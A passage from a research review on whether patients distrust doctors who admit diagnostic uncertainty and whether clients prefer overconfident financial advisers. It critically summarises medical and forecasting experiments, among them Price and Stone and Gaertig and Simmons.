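However, the people who rated the doctors were not the ones who heard them express doubt. The study therefore tested whether doctors who admit doubt to a worried stranger have less satisfied patients in general, and two visits show little of how a doctor usually talks. The doctors also rarely expressed uncertainty in the recordings, so there was little variation to compare. Despite the thousands of questionnaires, the comparison was between only 100 doctors, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

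The better-liked doctors were more likely to express empathy, though doctors did so in only 15% of the visits. *Physicians should empathize with patients who are worried*, a US government summary of the study, reports that doctors who showed empathy got higher ratings only if they had shown it to the actors with the unexplained pain. Reassurance was less dependable and sometimes made the patient more anxious. Doctors who are kind when they have no answer may be kinder in general, but the result fits the one from Portland: patients' opinions followed how doctors treated them, and admitting doubt had no separate effect.

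### "Let's see what happens"

The clearest evidence against voicing doubt comes from a British survey reviewed in *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*. Ogden and colleagues (2002) asked 66 GPs and 550 patients to predict how fourteen expressions of uncertainty would affect patients' confidence. Six were things a doctor might say, and eight were things a doctor might do.

Patients thought that the spoken expressions would damage their confidence most. They thought that looking something up in a book or on a computer was harmless or even helpful, but both they and the GPs thought that asking a nurse for advice would lower patients' confidence. This partly conflicts with Johnson and colleagues' videotape experiment, in which the doctor with the textbook did worst. But that doctor had first said he was unsure, so viewers may have been reacting to what he said.

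Cousin's (2012) doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Physician Communication Style as a Function of Patient Characteristics*, which draws on the survey, lists "let's see what happens" and "I don't know" among the more damaging phrases, and "I'm not sure about this" and "I need time to find out" among the less damaging. The inclusion of "let's see what happens" in the first group is surprising, since a doctor who says it hasn't admitted to any ignorance. Plausibly, it sounds like a decision to do nothing, whereas a doctor who needs time to find out has promised to do some work. This can't be the whole explanation, because a doctor who says "I'm not sure about this" hasn't promised anything either.

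Interviews with patients support the idea that inaction is part of the reason admitting uncertainty can damage trust. Bontempo (2026), in *Strengthening Patient-Clinician Communication to Prevent Dismissal of Patients’ Symptoms and Concerns*, presented findings from an earlier study of people with endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. One patient said that "I don't know" would not hurt her trust in a doctor unless the doctor "then did nothing about it". Bontempo concludes that doctors who disclose uncertainty must also commit to helping, for example by consulting a colleague, referring the patient to a specialist or booking another appointment.

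Doctors are often right to wait, because many symptoms clear up without treatment. A GP who plans to wait could say, "If this hasn't gone in two weeks, come back and we'll do a blood test." This is nearly the same plan as "let's see what happens", but it includes a date and a next step. Ogden's results suggest that patients would respond better to the specific version, although none of these studies compared the two.

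The patients who expected a GP's doubt to damage their confidence most were younger, of lower social class, and had known their GP for less time. A long relationship may protect a doctor who admits doubt. Mechúrová, Pomichálková and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in a Newly Established Physician–Patient Relationship*, note that patients tend to trust a doctor more when they have an ongoing relationship. But patients who can't stand an uncertain doctor may also leave, so that only tolerant ones remain after ten years. Ogden and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they surveyed patients at only one point in time.

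The reassuring results from Portland and Rochester are also less convincing because both studies surveyed people who were still seeing their doctors, and dissatisfied patients may already have left. The results are a poor guide to how a doctor's doubt affects patients on a first visit, who have no earlier experience of the doctor to weigh against that doubt and can most easily go elsewhere.

### Women doctors and male patients

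Cousin tried to resolve the conflict between earlier studies by looking at the sex of the doctor and the patient. Cousin, Schmid Mast and Jaunin-Stalder (2013) later published the two parts of this work as *When physician-expressed uncertainty leads to patient dissatisfaction*. In the first part, a vignette experiment, 120 adults recruited on Swiss university campuses imagined having had back pain for a couple of weeks and read what a doctor told them about it. The doctor was either a man or a woman and expressed either little doubt or a lot. For example, the more certain doctor said that warm or cold compresses don't work, while the less certain one said "I cannot tell you" whether they do. Participants then rated how satisfied they would have been, from 1 to 5.

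| Doctor in the story | Little doubt | A lot of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3.51 | 2.32 |
| Man | 2.72 | 2.49 |

Expressing doubt lowered the woman doctor's rating by 1.2 points and the man's by 0.2, a drop that could easily be chance. Cousin attributes the difference to prejudice: people expect less of women in high-status jobs, and take a woman's doubt as proof that they were right. The ratings don't fit that explanation well. People rated the two doubtful doctors about the same, but rated the confident woman 0.8 points higher than the confident man. If they distrusted women doctors, they should not have preferred the confident woman by so much. The evidence that the doctor's sex mattered at all is also only just significant (p = 0.049).

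In the second part, a field study, Cousin and colleagues filmed 36 GPs in French-speaking Switzerland with 69 patients. They excluded anyone who had seen the doctor more than four times, since long-standing patients who disliked their doctor would already have left. An observer who didn't know the hypothesis rated how much uncertainty each doctor expressed. Greater uncertainty was associated with lower patient satisfaction only when a female doctor saw a male patient. In the vignette experiment, the patient's sex had made no clear difference.

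This finding rests on very few people. Of the 36 men who took part, only 16 saw women doctors, because the team recruited at most one man per doctor. One or two unhappy men could produce the result, especially as the analysis had about a dozen predictors for 69 patients. There was also little dissatisfaction or doubt to analyse, as patients gave an average of 4.6 out of 5 and the observers' ratings of doubt averaged only 1.5 out of 10.

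The adjustments may also have hidden an effect for other doctors. Cousin and colleagues controlled for how dominant the doctor seemed, and their measure of dominance included whether the doctor came across as "self-confident" or "unsure". If patients dislike doubt because it makes a doctor seem unsure, controlling for that impression removes some of the effect the study was meant to detect.

Blanch, Hall and colleagues (2009) found the opposite pattern in *Is it good to express uncertainty to a patient?* They analysed 147 videotaped visits between medical students and actors, and showed some of the tapes to 244 people who imagined themselves as the patient. The more uncertainty a student expressed, the less satisfied viewers were and the less they liked the student, and both links were stronger for male students. Viewers may have been reacting to weak students who also hedged, but that would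 not explain why the links were stronger for men. Until someone repeats the Swiss study with several hundred patients, women doctors have no good reason to hide doubt that their male colleagues would admit.

### Nineteen studies and a mixed verdict

Dahm and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of uncertainty in primary care and concluded that patients' experiences were mixed. Patients generally liked empathy, listening and explanation. When doctors said outright that they didn't know, some studies found less trust and confidence, some found no difference, and some found more trust.

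The review covers 6,037 patients, but nearly four in five of them come from Epstein's waiting-room study. Many of the other studies are close analyses of a few conversations, or interviews with doctors about how patients react. Because the studies were so different, Dahm and colleagues sorted the findings by theme rather than combining them into one estimate. The studies measured different outcomes after different kinds of statement, and most were too small to detect a moderate effect, so "mixed" doesn't mean that good and bad effects cancel out.

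The review's summary table has two errors. It lists 43 patients for the Portland study instead of 216, apparently repeating the number of doctors. It also describes indirect expressions of doubt in Ogden's survey as harmless, although the main text correctly reports that "let's see what happens" harmed confidence.

Analyses of recorded conversations show how patients respond on the spot, which questionnaires miss. In some of them, patients said more after a hedged diagnosis than after a flat one, and felt more able to say that they had expected a different diagnosis. When doctors ruled out a serious disease and explained nothing further, patients tried to justify having come. Patients who talk more are not necessarily more satisfied, but a doctor who leaves room for disagreement may learn something useful about the symptoms.

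None of the 19 studies described how a doctor's silence about doubt affects patients' experience of care, such as their trust in the doctor. The review does report that patients felt frustrated when their symptoms remained unexplained and the doctor did not address the uncertainty. Recordings don't show whether a doctor who voices no doubt has none or is hiding it, so the visits "without doubt" in Portland or Switzerland include both. These studies compare doctors who voice doubt with doctors who don't. To test Kahneman's prediction, researchers would need to compare doctors who admit uncertainty with equally ignorant ones who sound sure, and see which ones patients go back to. None of the five main field studies recorded whether patients came back.

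### Doubt that the doctor hid

The limited evidence on concealed doubt comes from patients who found out about it, or believe they did. One endometriosis patient in Bontempo's study preferred a doctor who was honest about not knowing to one who said "Oh yeah, it's this" and dismissed her. She said that honesty would give her more faith in the doctor. Bontempo cites similar remarks from other studies. One patient with unexplained symptoms said that hearing a doctor admit to not knowing "would thrill me". Others complained of doctors who responded to a puzzling illness by mocking the patient or hinting at a psychiatric cause.

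Bontempo presents these remarks as a sign that the findings generalise. They show that the sentiment is not limited to endometriosis patients, but quotations can't show how common it is. Unlike patients whose minor illnesses clear up as expected, people with long-undiagnosed illnesses have often met doctors who were confident and wrong, and they are comparing an honest doctor with one who dismissed them.

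In *What Should We Aim for when Addressing Uncertainty from Serious Illness?*, the patient who wished that doctors would "come clean" said that she and her husband had been discussing end-of-life care because they didn't know how bad things were. The doctors' silence had not spared her any worry, since she had assumed the worst. She had also seen many doctors who each had a different opinion, which is one way patients discover uncertainty that nobody has mentioned to them. She was the only participant who identified as a patient, among mostly clinicians and researchers. A carer in another group was less concerned with whether the professional was right than with feeling that "the person who is looking after you" was competent. Carers like this might accept an honest doctor, but they might equally be misled by a confident one.

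*Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* reviews interviews with 20 young Norwegians who had survived cancer. Many had not fully understood why doctors were ordering invasive and sometimes painful tests, and the researchers titled one theme "But no one would tell". Patients, relatives and practitioners in a British study of how to talk about cancer risk thought that doctors should be truthful even if it caused more worry, and that dishonesty could damage trust.

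All of these accounts come from people with serious or persistent illnesses, who are the most likely to find out that a doctor was less sure than he sounded. The accounts are good evidence that patients can lose trust in a doctor when they discover that he hid his uncertainty. They can't show how often patients discover this, and patients with everyday complaints that go away by themselves probably rarely do.

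### What doctors expect

When doctors decide whether to voice doubt, they predict how the patient will react, and different doctors make opposite predictions. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) gave 36 British hospital doctors four written cases in which the diagnosis was uncertain. The doctors told an interviewer exactly what they would tell a typical patient, then explained their choices.

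| Case | What the doctor could have disclosed | Doctors who did |
|---|---|---|
| Change in bowel habit, probably irritable bowel syndrome | That the diagnosis was less than certain | About half |
| Anaemia, with tests still to come | That cancer was one possible cause | 42% |
| Chest pain, tests normal | That they could not explain the pain | 36% |
| Headache, scan normal | That they could not explain the headache | 25% |
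| Headache, scan normal | How good the scan is at detecting a bleed | 39% |

No test can confirm the diagnosis in the bowel case, so the half of the doctors who presented it as definite were expressing false certainty. About a third of the doctors offered the patients with chest pain or headache a guess at a harmless cause, such as a strained muscle or a migraine. The doctors were answering an interviewer who knew the case, and they may say more or less to a frightened patient.

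One of the doctors who thought openness builds trust said that a patient who turned out to have cancer after all would at least know the doctor had considered it. But another doctor, who chose not to mention that the scan could miss a bleed, explained, "You need to be confident, and that confidence goes on to your patients."

They also disagreed about worry. Most expected that mentioning an unlikely cancer would frighten people, but a few thought patients were already afraid of it and would feel better for hearing that the doctor had thought of it. Some feared that patients who heard about false negatives would demand more tests, whereas one thought an open discussion would help patients accept that they didn't need any.

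Ogden and colleagues asked doctors and patients the same questions, so their survey is the most direct check on these beliefs. Patients rated spoken expressions of doubt as more damaging than the GPs expected, so the doctors who worry about looking incompetent are right that there is a risk, at least when the doubt appears as a bare phrase on a questionnaire. The recordings from Portland and Rochester, where doctors expressed doubt as part of a longer conversation, support the doctors who think it does little harm. Interviews with patients support the belief that silence backfires if the doctor turns out to be wrong, but no one has measured how large that effect is.

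The evidence on worry better supports the majority of doctors, since the fuller account made participants in the British films more worried. But the minority are right about some patients. People who suspect something serious may not be calmed by a doctor who won't discuss it, just as reassurance sometimes made the Rochester actors more anxious.

Doctors also have reasons for concealing doubt that have little to do with patients' reactions. In a New Zealand study of back pain, reviewed in *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, some of the 11 GPs went against the guidelines by giving patients a specific diagnosis that the GPs couldn't make. They did this to reassure themselves as much as the patient. Clinicians in the focus groups on serious illness feared losing credibility with their colleagues, and many had learned in training that every problem has a correct answer. British GPs said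 they had too little time to explain uncertainty, and that some patients want "black and white answers".

Doctors can also admit doubt without saying "I don't know". *Negotiating uncertainty in clinical encounters* (2021), an analysis of 20 consultations in England, concludes that GPs protect their authority by talking about uncertainty indirectly and impersonally. A doctor might say "these things can be hard to pin down", which is true and doesn't question the doctor's own competence. The researchers inferred this effect on authority from the conversations rather than from patients' ratings.

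Many of the doctors in Cox's study said they adapt to the individual, but they differed on how to handle an anxious patient. Some would explain more, and others would mention fewer frightening possibilities. The field studies can't show which approach is right, because they report how patients reacted on average and seldom how anxious each patient was beforehand.

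## Which financial advisers clients prefer and pay

Researchers can test Kahneman's prediction more directly with financial forecasts than with medical consultations. They can invent two advisers with equally good records, make one sound more confident, and ask people which they would hire.

### Two advisers with the same record

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments with college students. In each, two invented advisers estimated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One gave moderate, reasonably well-calibrated probabilities, and the other gave more extreme, overconfident ones. According to Wake Forest University's press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, there were 24 stocks and both advisers predicted the same number correctly. Two thirds of the students said they would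 rather hire the overconfident adviser.

An invented record shows how this can happen. Suppose both advisers expect all 24 stocks to rise, and 18 of them do.

| | Moderate adviser | Extreme adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance that each stock will rise | 75% | 95% |
| Correct predictions | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Distance from the truth when a stock rises | 25 points | 5 points |
| Distance from the truth when a stock falls | 75 points | 95 points |
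| Average squared error | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The last row shows a standard penalty for probability forecasts, which counts a rise as 1 and a fall as 0 and weighs large misses heavily. The moderate adviser is perfectly calibrated and has the lower penalty. The extreme adviser does only slightly better than someone who always says 50% (0.25). But a client who compares the two advisers stock by stock will find that the extreme one was closer to the truth 18 times out of 24.

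In their third experiment, Price and Stone found that students wrongly thought the more confident adviser had made more correct predictions. Keeping two tallies over 24 stocks is tedious, and a rise that an adviser called 95% likely probably feels like a clearer success than one he called 75% likely. The students' estimates of how often each adviser was right and how much each one knew were related to which adviser they preferred. Price and Stone attribute this to the confidence heuristic. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspect that the result also depended on how much effort it took to check the advisers' records.

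This result is better evidence for Kahneman's prediction than anything in the medical studies. The students had feedback that most clients lack, and a majority still chose the worse-calibrated adviser. However, they paid no fee and had no money at stake, and a third preferred the moderate adviser.

In Cox and colleagues' films, by contrast, a majority of nearly the same size (64%) preferred the doctor who voiced more doubt. That doctor gave patients more information, whereas the moderate adviser offered nothing to make up for his lower probabilities. The adviser also didn't express doubt in the first person, so his experiment doesn't show how students would have reacted to "I am not sure".

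### Clients who distrust high confidence

More recent research suggests that some clients react the opposite way. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

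People who scored low on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise, as Price and Stone's students had, but people who scored high thought moderately confident forecasters were more expert than highly confident ones, and tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence. Palmeira and Heath found this difference both when people rated a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters.

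The reversal disappeared when the situation itself looked certain. A reflective client has reason to distrust an adviser who is 95% sure that a particular share will rise this month, because hardly anyone could know that. Being 95% sure that a fixed-rate savings account will pay its rate is ordinary, and gives the client no reason for distrust.

Palmeira and Heath could not assign people to be reflective, so something else about the high scorers may explain their reaction. For instance, they may know more about statistics or share prices and so recognise an implausible forecast.

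Their result also seems at odds with another finding from Price and Stone's third experiment. Students with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard, had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. But need for cognition scores reflect how much people say they enjoy thinking, while the reflection test measures whether they catch their own mistakes. Someone can enjoy analysing stocks and still fall for the surer adviser. The need for cognition result may also be a fluke, since it comes from a single experiment.

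If Palmeira and Heath are right, an adviser who pretends to be certain will attract some clients and put off others. Whether the adviser earns more by doing so depends on how many clients are reflective and how much money those clients have to invest. Price and Stone's results can't settle that, because their participants were college students, few of whom are looking for a financial adviser.

### Confidence that varies from one forecast to the next

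Palmeira and Heath also found that people judge an adviser by how the adviser's confidence varies across several forecasts.

| Share | Ines's confidence | Tom's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% |
| B | 80% | 55% |
| C | 80% | 90% |
| D | 80% | 60% |
| E | 80% | 75% |
| Average | 80% | 75% |

Ines is more confident on average, but Tom may look like the better expert because his confidence varies between companies. This suggests that he has studied each one and knows which forecasts are less reliable, while Ines may say 80% about everything. In Palmeira and Heath's experiments, advisers whose confidence varied more looked more expert. An adviser could lower their average confidence and still look more expert, as long as they also varied it more.

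This helps honest advisers, because anyone who reports their real confidence in a mix of easy and hard cases will give figures that vary. Varied figures also help clients if the high ones go with the forecasts that come true. If shares B and D fall and the others rise, Tom will have warned his client about the two forecasts that failed. But advisers can fake this sign of expertise too, because figures Tom picked at random would have looked just as impressive before the results came in.

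Clients may be able to tell when an adviser's confidence is a poor guide to his accuracy. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports experiments in which people received repeated advice from advisers who were equally confident on average. Participants put more trust in advisers who were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. They did this even without being told the correct answers, apparently by noticing whether an adviser was more confident when the two of them agreed. This only helps clients whose own opinions are better than guesses, and many people hire a financial adviser because they don't have such opinions.

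### Single figures and ranges

Managers who forecast their company's earnings can give investors a single figure or a range. Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, analysed 11 years of these forecasts and found that companies with more uncertain earnings were more likely to give a range. In their three experiments, investors liked slightly imprecise forecasts best, and the appeal faded as the range got wider.

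For a company that will probably earn about $2 a share, investors might therefore prefer a forecast of $1.95 to $2.05 over one of exactly $2.00, while a range of $1 to $3 would give them too little information. Du and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that investors want a forecast to be as precise as the information allows, but no more precise. Investors first judge whether a single figure or a range suits the subject. If a range does, they look for the narrowest one that seems reasonable.

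If so, false certainty should make people approve of a forecaster somewhat less, but it did not in Price and Stone's experiments. People may object to excessive precision only when they notice it, which could explain the difference. Investors know that nobody can predict a company's profit to the cent, but a student may not know that 95% confidence in a stock is absurd. The forecasters also differ, since investors don't hire the managers who issue earnings forecasts.

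Some managers seem to expect precision to impress investors. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports on an analysis of 2,918 companies over seven years by professors who call precision an "impression tactic". The professors also cite research finding that banks made increasingly precise statements during the 2008 financial crisis as they tried to convince investors that they were solvent. The bankers probably didn't think that investors preferred vagueness, though they could have been wrong.

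Clients may be more willing to accept a range if they think investments are hard to predict. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 299 people to imagine that they were looking for an adviser and had $2,500 to invest in a company. One adviser said the investment would be worth $6,000 in ten years, and the other said $5,000 to $7,000. People compared the two estimates on credibility, accuracy, honesty, realism and careful thought. The more they saw the return as a matter of chance rather than knowable in advance, the more they favoured the range (a correlation of 0.43).

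People answered both sets of questions in one survey, so comparing the advisers could have changed their views about chance. Those who preferred the adviser with the range were also choosing someone overconfident, though less so than the other adviser. Over ten years, a single company's shares can easily lose most of their value or multiply several times, so a forecast of $5,000 to $7,000 is too narrow.

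### Confident forecasts of bad news

A client may also dislike a confident forecast because of what it predicts. In *Examining the tradeoff between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, Stavrova and Evans (2019) asked Americans recruited online to imagine that they owned a small clothing business and had hired two analysts to forecast next year's sales. One group read that the surer analyst was also more optimistic. In the first experiment, he was 80% certain of 5% growth, while the other analyst was 76% certain of 1% growth. For the second group, the researchers swapped the growth figures, so the surer analyst predicted lower growth.

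Participants said which analyst they would rely on and which they would hire again. In the table, 1 means a strong preference for the less certain analyst, 9 a strong preference for the more certain one, and 5 no preference.

| | Surer analyst more optimistic | Surer analyst less optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: rely on | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Experiment 1: hire again | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Experiment 3: rely on | 6.5 | 6.5 |
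| Experiment 3: hire again | 6.3 | 6.5 |

In the first experiment, with 144 people, the preference for the more certain analyst nearly disappeared when his forecast was less welcome. In the third, 230 people played the client. The analysts gave the business an 80% or 60% chance of meeting its sales goals, and were 80% or 60% certain of that forecast. People preferred the more certain analyst whether or not his news was good.

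Certainty seems to have had a somewhat larger effect in the third experiment, where the gap in certainty was much wider (20 points instead of 4), but the bigger change was that good news stopped mattering. If the two effects add up, then in the question about whom to rely on, being surer increased the preference for an adviser by about 1 point in the first experiment and 1.5 in the third. Good news increased it by about 0.7 points in the first and had no effect in the third. Stavrova and Evans suggest that a growth figure is easier to grasp than a chance of meeting a target, and that missing a target may not seem threatening to an owner who can change it.

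Preferring the surer analyst was reasonable in these scenarios, because nothing suggested he was overconfident. The experiments therefore show that clients value confidence, but not that they reward false certainty.

Stavrova and Evans also asked other participants to play the analyst, and these participants overestimated how much clients wanted good news. In the second experiment, they thought that a surer but less optimistic forecast would make the client less likely to rehire them (3.8 on the same scale), but the clients in the first experiment had been roughly neutral (5.4). The "analysts" also lost their strong preference for the surer method when it gave the less optimistic forecast.

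These "analysts" were only imagining the job, but if professionals make the same mistake, some will give clients more optimistic forecasts than they need to. The GPs in Ogden's survey made the opposite mistake. They underestimated how much patients thought hearing a doctor express doubt would damage their confidence.

### First impressions and what people would pay

In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) studied what people would pay an adviser. Their experiment did not vary whether the advisers admitted uncertainty, so it offers only indirect evidence of how clients react when they do.

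In December 2014, 2,003 Australians watched videos of two advisers who disagreed about four topics: paying off credit card debt, merging retirement accounts, diversifying investments and fund fees. Only one adviser was right on each topic, and each was right twice. Participants chose whose advice to follow and earned an entry in a prize draw for A$50 each time they chose correctly.

Participants chose correctly 88% of the time on credit card debt but only 64% of the time on fund fees. When the topic was hard, they relied more on what they already thought of the adviser. An adviser who displayed a professional certification led by 2.6 percentage points on the two easier topics and 5 points on the two harder ones.

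Agnew and colleagues used these choices to model how clients form an opinion of an adviser. Suppose a client thinks there is a 60% chance that an adviser is good. Clearly good advice should raise that figure, and clearly bad advice should lower it. If the client can't tell whether the advice is good or bad, the figure should stay at 60%. But a client with confirmation bias counts such advice as good if they already think well of the adviser, and as bad if they don't.

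The bias can build up quickly. In the model, a good adviser gives good advice three times out of four, and a bad adviser one time in four. Each piece of advice that the client counts as good therefore triples the odds that the adviser is good. After the same four unclear recommendations, a biased client who started out 60% sure that the adviser is good will be 99% sure, while one who started out 40% sure will be 99% sure that the adviser is bad.

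The model classified 63% of participants as having this bias. It fitted their choices better than a model in which everybody ignored unclear advice, but it was based on only a few choices per person and assigned everyone to one of two extreme types. Real clients may fall between them.

Participants also said whether they would pay a particular fee, between $50 and $750, for an hour with either adviser. Agnew and colleagues worked out an example in which one adviser makes a good first impression with clearly good advice, and clients would pay $176 more for that adviser than for the other. After three unclear recommendations from each adviser, unbiased clients would still pay $176 more, while biased clients would pay $214 more, an increase of 22%, although the paper gives it as 18%.

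The researchers estimated that people would pay an average of $1,722 more for the adviser they preferred, with a 95% interval from $189 to $4,639. The estimate is rough, and nobody actually paid these sums. Most of the interval lies above the highest fee that anyone had considered.

In this experiment, every adviser gave a definite recommendation, and "unclear" means that the client couldn't tell whether it was right. The results suggest how an adviser who feigns certainty could keep a client for years. If the first meeting goes well, the client may treat any advice they can't check as further evidence that the adviser is good. By the same logic, admitting doubt might do more damage at a first meeting than later, but the experiment did not test this.

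In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants could buy stock price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts or peers, and then use them to make their own forecasts for money. They were willing to pay most for the algorithms' forecasts, although these were no more accurate than the others, and they generally paid more for advice than it was worth to them. This shows that people will spend money on a source's reputation rather than its record. But the study compared kinds of adviser, not more and less confident ones, so it doesn't show whether people would also pay more for confident advice.

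### Clients of real advisers

Agnew and colleagues cite several studies of advisers and investors outside the laboratory. A survey of 6,000 consumers in eight European Union countries found that advisers had influenced 58% of individual investors' stock purchases. Other researchers found that advisers exploit their clients' biases, and an Australian regulator found that clients kept trusting advisers who gave them poor advice.

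These findings fit the idea that clients have trouble judging what they buy, but none of them isolates the effect of admitting uncertainty. Clients may stay with a poor adviser because he sounds sure, but they may also stay because he is friendly, because a relative recommended him, or because moving their savings is a nuisance.

An advice firm could test this by having its advisers give some clients, chosen at random, a single figure for next year's return and give the others an honest range around the same figure. The firm could count how many clients in each group moved their money elsewhere. It would have to follow them through at least one bad year, because clients who heard only the single figure might be happier until the forecast failed.

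## Saying "I am not sure" compared with giving a range or a probability

None of the advisers in the finance experiments said "I'm not sure", so those experiments can't show whether clients mind hearing that more than an uncertain forecast. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons varied the two separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants.

### Doubtful advisers and uncertain advice

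In the first six studies, people recruited online predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games. For each game they read one line of advice from a different person. The advice was good because Gaertig and Simmons based it on betting markets, whose odds are well calibrated. Some advisers began with "I am not sure" and others didn't. Independently of that, some gave a definite prediction and others an uncertain one.

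| | Certain advice | Uncertain advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confident adviser | "The Cubs will win this game." | "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win this game." |
| Doubtful adviser | "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win this game." | "I am not sure, but I think there is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win this game." |

Chicago Booth Review quotes slightly longer versions of the first three wordings, and the fourth combines them. The adviser in the top left cell expresses false certainty, because a team with a 57% chance of winning loses more than four games in ten. These studies test Kahneman's prediction more directly than the two recent medical experiments, because neither experiment included a falsely certain expert.

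Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the results at length, reports that how confident the adviser sounded had a large effect on these ratings. People rated advisers lower when they said "I am not sure" and, in one study, higher when they said "I am very confident". Uncertainty in the advice itself did not lower the ratings, with one exception.

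| Form of the advice | Example | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Range | "The Bucks and the Cavaliers will score between 197 and 217 points" | No worse |
| Exact chance | "a 57% chance" | Better |
| Approximate chance | "about a 57% chance" | Better |
| Percentage confidence | "I am 57% confident" | The same |
| Comparison | "more likely to win" | No worse |
| "Probably" | "will probably win" | Worse |

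The "57% confident" adviser talks about his own state of mind and admits to a good deal of doubt, yet he did as well as the adviser who flatly predicted a win. People therefore seem to object to "not sure" rather than to an adviser who says "I" and gives a modest figure.

The result for "probably" is harder to explain. "More likely to win" and "will probably win" both mean that the chance is above 50%, but only "will probably win" lowered ratings. Perhaps "more likely" sounds like a finding about the two teams, while "probably" sounds like an adviser backing away from a prediction. The exception matters in practice because "probably" is one of the first words experts use when they are trying to be honest.

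Participants also made their own predictions for money after reading the advice. They were no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice, so politeness towards a modest adviser does not fully explain the ratings.

### Choosing between two advisers

In the last two studies, participants chose between an adviser who made predictions with false certainty and one who gave approximate chances. When the adviser who gave chances came second, 82.4% of participants preferred that adviser. When that adviser came first, about 84% did, so the order hardly mattered.

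This majority is much larger than the two thirds of students who preferred Price and Stone's overconfident adviser, and it had the opposite preference. One explanation is that a percentage contains more information. "The Cubs will win" could come from someone who thinks their chance is 51% or 99%, and someone deciding how much to bet would want to know which. But people also favoured an adviser who said "more likely" over one who made flat predictions, and "more likely" contains no number, so some of them must have liked the advice for being realistic.

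The design probably made the preference stronger than it would be among real clients in two ways. Participants saw both advisers side by side, which made the difference between them obvious, as it did in Cox and colleagues' films. And anyone who follows baseball knows that a slight favourite often loses, whereas many clients couldn't tell when an adviser was exaggerating the chances of something similar. Participants also paid neither adviser.

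### The same best guess with and without an interval

In 12 studies from 2023, Gaertig and Simmons compared how people used an adviser's best guess when it came with a confidence interval and when it came alone. The 17,615 participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and in ten of the studies they chose whether to submit the adviser's number or their own.

| What people predicted | Participants | Adviser | Chose the adviser's guess: no interval | Chose the adviser's guess: interval | Significant? |
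|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball points | 381 | Model | 32.3% | 35.4% | No |
| Basketball points | 377 | Model | 18.7% | 25.0% | Yes |
| Basketball points (one choice for all games) | 376 | Model | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
| Baseball hits | 1,076 | Model | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
| Baseball hits | 1,222 | Model | 39.6% | 40.5% | No |
| Baseball hits | 1,233 | Human | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
| Baseball hits | 1,205 | Model | 30.1% | 32.4% | No |
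| American football points | 1,156 | Model | 35.3% | 39.1% | Yes |
| American football points | 3,842 | Model | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
| Other people's preferences | 1,959 | Human | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% interval), 40.8% (95% interval) | Yes |

The other two studies measured how far people moved towards the advice. Both also favoured the interval, one of them significantly, which brings the total to 11 out of 12. If intervals had no effect, the chance of at least 11 studies favouring them would be about 1 in 300.

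The effect is small, though. In the sports studies, where the adviser was a model, adding an interval led people to take its number in about three more cases out of every hundred. Most people ignored the adviser with or without an interval, although its guesses were closer to the truth than their own in every study where the advice was meant to be good.

The comparison was also less stark than the one in the 2018 paper. People who saw no interval still read that a number was the model's "best prediction" or the adviser's "best guess", which implies that it may be wrong. Because neither version expressed false certainty, these studies show that an adviser loses nothing by spelling out the uncertainty, but not that an honest adviser does better than a dishonest one.

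The interval helped the two human advisers by 4 points in one study and 6 in the other, at least as much as it helped the typical statistical model. But participants knew little about these advisers beyond the fact that they were human. In the last study, they knew only that the adviser was a person who had answered the same questions. They never heard or saw the adviser, so they could not notice any hesitation or charm.

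A best guess with an interval has a practical advantage for clients who need a single figure, because it gives them one and shows how far off it could be. The blogger who quotes the 2018 results prepares population projections for local councils and reports that planners usually want one number to plan around.

### How far people move towards the advice

In two of the 12 studies, participants could revise their own prediction instead of choosing between two numbers. Gaertig and Simmons measured the change with a standard formula:

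weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) ÷ (adviser's prediction − first prediction)

In one of these studies, conducted in July 2020, participants predicted how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. Suppose someone first guesses 170,000, sees a model's best estimate of 146,000, and changes their answer to 158,000. They have moved 12,000 of the 24,000 between their first guess and the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had ignored the model and 1 if they had adopted its figure.

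The average weight was 0.48 without an interval and 0.52 with one. With the interval, the person in the example would move about 1,000 deaths further towards the model's figure. In the other study, on American football, the weights were 0.30 and 0.32, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Bad advice with an interval

Intervals also made people more likely to follow bad advice. In the baseball study with a human adviser, the adviser's prediction was a random number of hits. Participants would have done better to trust themselves, but adding a 90% interval raised the share who took the adviser's number from 31% to 35%. In the next study, some participants got good advice and others got random advice. Those who got good advice were 8 percentage points more likely to follow it, but adding an interval increased the use of both kinds equally.

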